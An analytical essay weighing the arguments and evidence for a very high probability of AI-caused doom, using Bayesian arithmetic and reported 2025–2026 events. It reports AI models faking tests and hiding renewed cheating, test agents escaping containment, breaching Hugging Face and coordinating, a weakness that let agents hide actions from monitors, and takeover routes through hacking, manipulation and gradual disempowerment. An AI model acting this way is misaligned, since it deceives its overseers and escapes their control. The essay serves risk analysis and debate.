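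Collier thinks they apply this rule unevenly, and calls their thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". She points out that in 2006 Yudkowsky already expected AIs to end up with alien values, though he assumed then that people would program them by hand. The book now draws the same conclusion partly from the fact that AIs are grown through training. This history suggests that training is not what originally convinced him, although two different arguments can support the same true conclusion. Collier also finds recent failures less alien than the book implies. For example, a chatbot trained on human writing flatters people because flattery keeps them using it.

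Evidence from programming tasks is harder for the optimists to explain. Adelstein told Harms that existing models were not so much nice as passive. They "weren't agentic", meaning that they did little on their own initiative. Their behaviour on tasks is therefore a fairer test of his optimism than their behaviour in chat. Yudkowsky and Soares report that in February 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming problems by faking tests. According to one user, it apologised when caught, then cheated again in places that were harder to spot. Someone who expected ordinary training to produce obedient agents should find this surprising. If the result was twice as likely on the pessimistic view as on the optimistic one, a person who gave the pessimistic view a 50 per cent chance should now give it 67 per cent.

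Anthropic noticed in its own evaluations that one of its models sometimes returned the values a test expected without solving the general problem. This falls well short of showing that the model has fatal goals. It may have learned a wrong but non-lethal goal, such as passing tests to earn reward.

Anyone who reasons from these systems to superintelligence has to assume that the lessons carry over. An optimist has to assume that good behaviour will last when the AI becomes far more capable and has a real opportunity to take power. A pessimist who cites bad behaviour has to assume that it comes from lasting goals, not from confusion that more capable AIs would outgrow, and that those AIs would keep the goals. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves warn against confidently assuming that lessons from language models will transfer, because a new kind of AI might replace language models or an AI might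 rebuild itself.

That warning weakens the evidence for everyone. Suppose an observation is four times as likely if alignment fails (80 per cent) as if it succeeds (20 per cent), but only if today's AIs resemble superintelligence in the relevant way. If they don't, it is 50 per cent likely either way. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they do should treat the observation as only 1.9 times as likely if alignment fails, and raise their probability of failure from 50 to 65 per cent instead of 80. Someone with a very high estimate of doom who thinks current AIs can teach us very little has to get almost all of the factor of 19 from general arguments.

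### How far the public case goes

For a superintelligence to have fatal goals, it has to pursue something on a large scale and over a long time, that goal has to be far enough from human values to be lethal, and developers have to miss the error or fail to correct it while they still can. For the overall probability to be 95 per cent, these three conditions must average 98.3 per cent. A reader who finds the pessimists persuasive on every point might give each condition 90 per cent, which makes the overall probability 73 per cent.

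Given the published arguments, 90 per cent seems too high for the claim about lethal distance, because nobody has measured how small that distance must be to be safe. It is a fair estimate for the claim that developers won't correct every error, if they build superintelligence with today's understanding. A total of 70 or 75 per cent is therefore fairly easy to defend, but 95 is not. A sympathetic reviewer in *Book Review* accepts the book's thesis after adding "probably" before "dies". The published arguments don't rule out a much lower estimate either, but Grace describes her objections as gaps in the argument that somebody may be able to fill, so they don't justify confidence that alignment will succeed.

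High estimators also have evidence that readers cannot easily inspect. MIRI says it has spent two decades on the technical problem. Its workshops on making AI accept correction were unsuccessful, though the mathematicians there included an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist. *The title is reasonable* paraphrases a line, probably from an earlier draft of the book's online resources, that called this experience the real reason for MIRI's confidence. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* also traces that confidence to technical intuitions from such work. Its author thinks people can rightly be confident about something unprecedented, but that others are basically right to resist such confidence until someone addresses their doubts.

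The failed attempts are some evidence that today's methods lead to fatal goals. But a few workshops would probably also fail on a hard problem that thousands of researchers could eventually solve, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that people have put far more effort into string theory. Suppose the failures were 95 per cent likely if today's methods lead to fatal goals and 60 per cent likely if they don't. Someone who was already 80 per cent confident that they do should then become about 86 per cent confident. Getting from 86 to 95 per cent would take further evidence that is about three times as likely if the methods lead to fatal goals as if they don't.

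The workshops also tested something slightly different from the thesis, namely whether they could find a mathematical design that would make an AI accept correction. Their failure is good evidence that nobody has such a design. It is weaker evidence about what goals an AI would get from training on examples, because developers who train AIs that way don't use such a design.

People who have spent years on a problem may notice patterns they can't put into a short argument, and Harms is right that a reviewer without that experience can't dismiss their judgment as irrational. But the reviewer can ask whether others with similar experience are equally sure. Paul Christiano has also worked on alignment for years, and his reported estimate is only 20 per cent. According to Yudkowsky, people in the effective altruism movement, which has funded much of the research on alignment, spent a decade arguing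 over whether to believe him or Christiano.

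## Testing the steps that it is built, that warnings fail and that humanity loses

An unconditional forecast of 95 per cent requires more than certainty that alignment will fail. People also have to build the AI, warnings have to fail to stop them, and the AI has to defeat humanity. If all four steps are required, their probabilities must average 98.7 per cent. A forecast of extinction adds a fifth step, that the AI leaves nobody alive, which raises the required average to 99.0 per cent.

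Yudkowsky now declines to give a number, but Kraus recalls that he once told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. This forecast is unconditional, and for it to come true AI would have to kill Roose before old age or an illness did. For a 99.5 per cent chance, the five steps would have to average 99.9 per cent.

### Someone builds it

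In 2021, Soares gave an 85 per cent chance that dangerous AI would be feasible by 2070, and Carlsmith gave 65 per cent. Soares explained his estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He said that fifteen years earlier, people had thought AI was far off because it could not recognise images, play Go or write simple programs, and that it had since learned to do nearly all of these things. When he asked what still stood in the way, people could name only intangibles. Before about 2014, he said, people at conferences had boldly listed what AI couldn't do, but afterwards they avoided committing themselves.

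Carlsmith replied that people may understand the problem too poorly to name the obstacles. Neuroscience has made impressive progress for more than 50 years, yet researchers may still be less than halfway to copying a human brain in software. He also pointed out that AI could not yet do a huge number of the jobs people do. Soares expected the remaining abilities to arrive almost together, while Carlsmith thought AI might master short tasks well before long ones.

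Soares said that certain kinds of theorem-proving would change his mind about how close the danger was, and that he would be willing to predict they would come "just before the end". In November 2026, thezvi's newsletter *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's Claude and a human collaborator, Levent Alpoge, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Kraus writes that in Yudkowsky and Soares's fictional story of an AI takeover, the AI can solve this same problem by the time it finishes training.

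Soares did not say exactly which theorems he had in mind, and proving theorems is far short of being able to defeat humanity. The same newsletter calls AIs "remarkably bad" at writing, so their abilities are still as uneven as Carlsmith expected. But those abilities now extend beyond mathematics. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the leading models now solve complex problems with many steps and write their own internal code. Soares thought the world would already be in the endgame once AI contributed significantly to AI research, and that the speed-up might decide whether the endgame lasted three months or three years.

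Suppose AI this capable was ten times as likely to exist by 2026 in worlds where dangerous AI arrives by 2070 as in worlds where it doesn't. Carlsmith's estimate should then rise from 65 per cent to 95, and Soares's from 85 to 98. If it was only five times as likely, the estimates should rise to 90 and 97. The lower factor may be fairer, because AI could prove theorems and write code in many worlds where progress later stalls. The superforecasters had already raised their median for this premise to 80 per cent by May 2023, well before these results.

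Pessimists once doubted this step more than any other, but it is now among those they doubt least. A probability of around 95 per cent seems reasonable for people becoming able to build such AI by 2070, and a higher one with no deadline. But if this step is 95 per cent likely, every other step must be certain for the total to reach 95 per cent.

### Warnings fail to stop them

People who can build superintelligence might still decide not to. Doom by this route requires any ban to fail eventually, because a temporary pause leaves the danger in place unless people use the time to solve alignment.

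Let w be the chance of a serious but survivable AI disaster, and s the chance that it leads to a lasting worldwide ban. If nothing else could bring about such a ban, the chance that people go ahead is

1 − (w × s)

The table shows how high s can be for someone whose total is 95 per cent. The middle column divides the doubt equally among four steps, and the last column assigns all of it to this step.

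| Chance of a serious warning | Highest chance of a lasting ban, equal share of doubt | Highest chance of a lasting ban, all of the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 50% |
| 25% | 5% | 20% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 100% | 1.3% | 5% |

Someone who gives a very high estimate of doom therefore has to think that a serious warning is unlikely or that people would almost certainly waste it, and Soares thought both.

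He expected few survivable disasters because he thought an AI's power would rise sharply as the quality of its thinking improved. He could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds. Similarly, an AI that could get 90 per cent of the way to designing a microscopic machine would not get 90 per cent of the machine's usefulness.

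Carlsmith found the comparison with six-year-olds fairly convincing but was less sure about the machine. The first powered aeroplanes, in 1903, flew only hundreds of feet, and aeroplanes needed years of improvement before they could cross the Atlantic. If AI's ability to do harm grows as gradually, there should be a long period in which it can cause disasters that people survive.

Soares also predicted that if a warning did come, people would "squander it completely", as he expected them to do with the coronavirus pandemic. He thought restricting AI would be even harder than ending research that makes viruses more dangerous, because only a handful of academics defend that research, while AI has enormous business interests behind it and benefits that everyone can see. He thought researchers would want to keep believing in their work and could easily blame a disaster on the AI being too stupid.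 He doubted that a warning would "even make a dent" in the momentum behind AI research.

Carlsmith replied that people sometimes overreact to new technology. Fairly small accidents had provoked a strong backlash against self-driving cars and nuclear power, and he thought similar fear could help with AI. Soares accepted only that a disaster as large as Carlsmith's example of 50 million deaths might be enough.

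### What happened after the breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a widely used AI platform. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reports that the agents coordinated without human direction and took some private code. OpenAI described the breach as a warning shot, and said that none of its customers' data was affected and that the test conditions did not reflect its normal products.

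Another OpenAI model gained limited internet access in September, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had tightened security and cut off internet access. The company also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the company figure quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI had released two more models by late November, according to thezvi.

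Much of this supports Soares. OpenAI treated the incidents mainly as security faults it could fix before carrying on. Soares had expected developers to blame the AI's stupidity, but blaming the test conditions also gives them a reason to think the next system will be fine.

The White House response was also mild. At the end of September, the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump, promising internal controls, outside auditors and independent committees to oversee them. The accord is voluntary, though iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding. He does not share the fear that AI could escape human control, and says that nobody can slow its development. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed at a December meeting to hire auditors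 by the end of the year and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January. None of these commitments limits how powerful the companies' AI can be.

Congress has moved slowly too, and its response is a strong example for Soares's case. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, two members of the House introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that it was still in committee four months later. The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the breach that prompted it, which began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

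But the breach did far less damage than any disaster Soares and Carlsmith discussed, and the political reaction has been large relative to that damage. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). A poll that month found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI development, and the Associated Press describes a new campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all development of the most advanced AI.

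The November elections gave the Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) puts the figure at 56 per cent and adds that voters passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres. These results are weaker evidence than they look, because someone who votes against a data centre may be worried about electricity bills and have no opinion about superintelligence.

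*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three later, more relevant bills that would give the government power to block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also let a regulator limit how quickly companies increase their AI's abilities, and could in effect ban AI research that runs without people. However, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Associated Press reports that lawmakers have not agreed on which ideas could become law, and Trump has opposed anything that might hold the industry back.

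### Was this the kind of warning Soares meant?

Soares predicted that disasters costing a trillion dollars will be rare, and he was willing to raise the figure to ten trillion. The breach cost far less, so it doesn't test his prediction. It does show that an AI can take serious unauthorised actions while it is still far too weak to kill everyone. Months and several new models later, AIs are still far too weak to do that. This fits Carlsmith's picture of gradual progress somewhat better than a jump from harmless to lethal over a weekend, but such a jump could still come.

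The breach is a better test of how people react to warnings. Soares said that people squander every warning, and a small one like this should be the easiest to ignore. Yet a company stopped training its best models, though only for 11 days, and politicians proposed laws that would have been hard to imagine in 2021. This is at least some evidence against his claim. Not all of it was a response to the breach, because the public was already worried about jobs, electricity and the speed of AI progress.

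A lasting worldwide ban would require far more. Everything described here happened in the United States, but a ban would also have to hold in every other country with enough computing power, for as long as superintelligence remained dangerous. Soares can reasonably say that a burst of bills and an 11-day pause are what people would see while a warning was being squandered.

A very high estimate leaves little room for even weak evidence against it. Suppose that before July someone gave a lasting ban a 2 per cent chance, and that they think the reaction was twice as likely in a world that will eventually agree on a ban as in one that won't. Their estimate should rise to about 4 per cent. The change is small, but 4 per cent is about three times the 1.3 per cent that each step gets if the doubt is split equally.

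Yudkowsky and Soares, both high estimators, are campaigning for governments to ban superintelligence, and they say the situation is not hopeless. *The title is reasonable* calls a global pause extremely difficult but says its author has heard no real argument that it is less possible than Trump's election once seemed. Anyone who gives the campaign even a 10 per cent chance of preventing doom can't also hold an unconditional estimate above 90 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this contradiction when they make their claims conditional on governments failing to act, but the forecast to Roose had no such condition.

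No government has yet put a binding limit on how capable an AI can be, and the technology is advancing faster than the bills meant to regulate it. The chance that people go ahead seems to be between 80 and 90 per cent. A higher figure was easier to defend in 2021, because nobody had yet seen how the public would react to AI agents attacking a real company.

### Humanity loses

If people build a misaligned superintelligence, it would still have to defeat humanity. Some defenders of the book think it would do so by definition. *The title is reasonable* takes "it" in the book's title to mean an AI smart enough to confidently defeat humanity, including one that starts out weaker but can gain power without being caught.

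This definition can't make an unconditional forecast more certain. Suppose someone is 97 per cent sure that people will build an AI better than any human at nearly every mental task, and 90 per cent sure that such an AI could defeat humanity. The combined chance is 87 per cent. If they count only AIs that could win, the second step becomes certain, but the chance that anyone builds one falls to 87 per cent, so the total stays the same.

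The post also discusses the objection that no sharp line separates AIs that can defeat humanity from AIs that can't. People can keep making a takeover harder, so how intelligent an AI must be to succeed depends partly on people's defenses. The author finds this fairly interesting and says it may have helped inspire research on control, which looks for ways to get useful work safely from AIs that people don't trust.

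In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that an AI would win. He thinks that to overpower everyone, an AI mainly needs to be very good at thinking. With an internet connection, it could earn money anonymously and hire people to do physical work. Living cells show that molecular machines are possible, and physics has already allowed surprising things, such as nuclear power. He also thinks the AI would have the easier task, because people need to stop every dangerous AI and still leave the world in good hands, while an AI that doesn't care about them can use any method that destroys them.

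Carlsmith noticed that the most frightening scenarios depended on microscopic machines or engineered diseases, especially when combined with almost unlimited hacking ability. Without these, he found it harder to describe how an AI could take over through persuasion, economic success or control of ordinary weapons. Soares answered that hacking, microscopic machines and biology were easily enough for his argument, along with manipulating human minds and future discoveries in physics.

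A high estimate is much easier to justify if the AI has several separate ways to win. If it has five, and each has only a 58 per cent chance of working when the others have failed, its overall chance of winning is 98.7 per cent. But one obstacle might block them all. If there is a 10 per cent chance that every decisive weapon would take years of experiments that people would notice, the AI's chance of winning can't be much above 90 per cent, however many weapons it can think of.

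Kraus finds several such obstacles in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. Their fictional AI succeeds partly because its makers ignore signs that it is thinking in a language they can't follow, and because companies and biology laboratories have poor security. Kraus suggests that cheap AI monitors could continually read a more powerful AI's memories and messages. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would need few experiments, because it could run simulations, learn more from existing data and design its technology with large margins for error. It would use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could greatly speed up its work, but doubts that an AI only moderately smarter than people could easily invent something like self-replicating microscopic factories.

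He also thinks other AIs might help defend humanity, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to conspire against it. The July breach is some evidence for conspiracy. Avcioglu reports that two OpenAI models were involved, that the agents shared technical information, and that OpenAI detected the activity six days after the intrusion ended. But these agents came from one company and were taking part in the same tests. They had no reason to oppose one another, so their cooperation is weak evidence of what a rival company's AI would do if it were guarding a network they wanted to enter.

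OpenAI's later tests provide evidence for both sides. The Straits Times reports that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed such weaknesses in its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. Asianet Newsable reports that the company's own tests found no way onto the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. Its agents also discovered a flaw in widely used software, which OpenAI reported to the software's maintainers. AI can therefore help defenders find weaknesses before an attacker does, although defenders have to fix nearly all of them because an attacker may need only one.

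Confidence in this step should depend on the AI. If it is far more capable than every human organisation, and no comparable AI is on humanity's side, 95 per cent or more seems reasonable. If it is the first AI that thinks it might win, the chance is lower, perhaps much lower, because it could misjudge its position. A failed attempt would also be a warning that might persuade people to stop.

People could also lose power without a fight, by letting AIs make more and more of their decisions. thezvi reports a debate about whether companies that build very powerful AI can avoid handing power over to it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how this loss could become permanent: people transfer important authority to AIs, gradually lose any real influence, and then lose the means of getting it back. They point out that delegation alone is not enough, since people might keep institutions that could reverse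 the arrangement and the right to replace the AIs. Because people could lose control this way, a forecast that they will lose it requires less certainty that AIs would defeat them militarily, but people who have lost control this way may still be alive.

### From losing control to extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes. In extinction, every human is dead. In irreversible collapse, people may survive but can never rebuild a civilisation with a worthwhile future. In permanent disempowerment, people may even prosper, but they have permanently lost any real say in what happens to civilisation.

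They set out a chain of events for outcomes that begin with a disaster. An AI has serious effects in the real world, the harm spreads widely, and efforts to stop it fail. A civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, then people fail to preserve or rebuild what they need, and the loss becomes permanent. Each step requires its own argument. Showing that AI could cause a global disaster does not show that everyone would die, because people live in many places and conditions, and some might adapt.

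This is a strong objection to forecasts of extinction by accident or human misuse. If AI-controlled infrastructure failed everywhere, or terrorists used AI to start a plague, people might well survive on remote islands or in isolated villages. But a hostile superintelligence could search for them. It might also kill everyone without trying to, for example by using so much energy that the planet became too hot to live on. Sienicki and Sienicki allow for this when they say that some steps may happen together and that an outcome can become permanent during the catastrophe.

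Whether a victorious AI would leave survivors then depends mainly on what it wants. The argument that a slightly kind AI would spare people assumes that it would give up little by doing so. *The title is reasonable* argues that it would give up a great deal. To keep Earth habitable, the AI would have to use the planet's resources more slowly, and because of the delay it would never reach many galaxies that it otherwise could have. It would therefore have to be actively kind to spare people.

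This reply isn't decisive, because many galaxies may still be a tiny fraction of everything the AI could reach. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for humanity's sake might accept that loss, but one with only a minor interest in people, which it would drop whenever it could gain more from something else, would not. Nobody knows how a trained AI would weigh this loss against human survival, so it is hard to be nearly certain of either outcome.

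Survival might not be much comfort, because an AI might change humans as thoroughly as humans changed wolves in breeding dogs. According to the same post, Yudkowsky and Soares remind readers who hope that AI will keep people as pets that people keep dogs, not wolves. Someone who forecasts only a permanent loss of control can ignore whether anyone survives.

Someone who forecasts extinction has to account for the chance that some people survive. The post's author allows a 9 per cent chance that niceness makes some difference. If that were the chance that at least a few people survive, the chance of extinction could not exceed 91 per cent. With a 95 per cent chance that humanity loses control, it would be about 86 per cent. Yudkowsky's forecast to Roose of a 99.5 per cent chance of death allows at most a 0.5 per cent chance that the AI spares him, even if every earlier step is certain.
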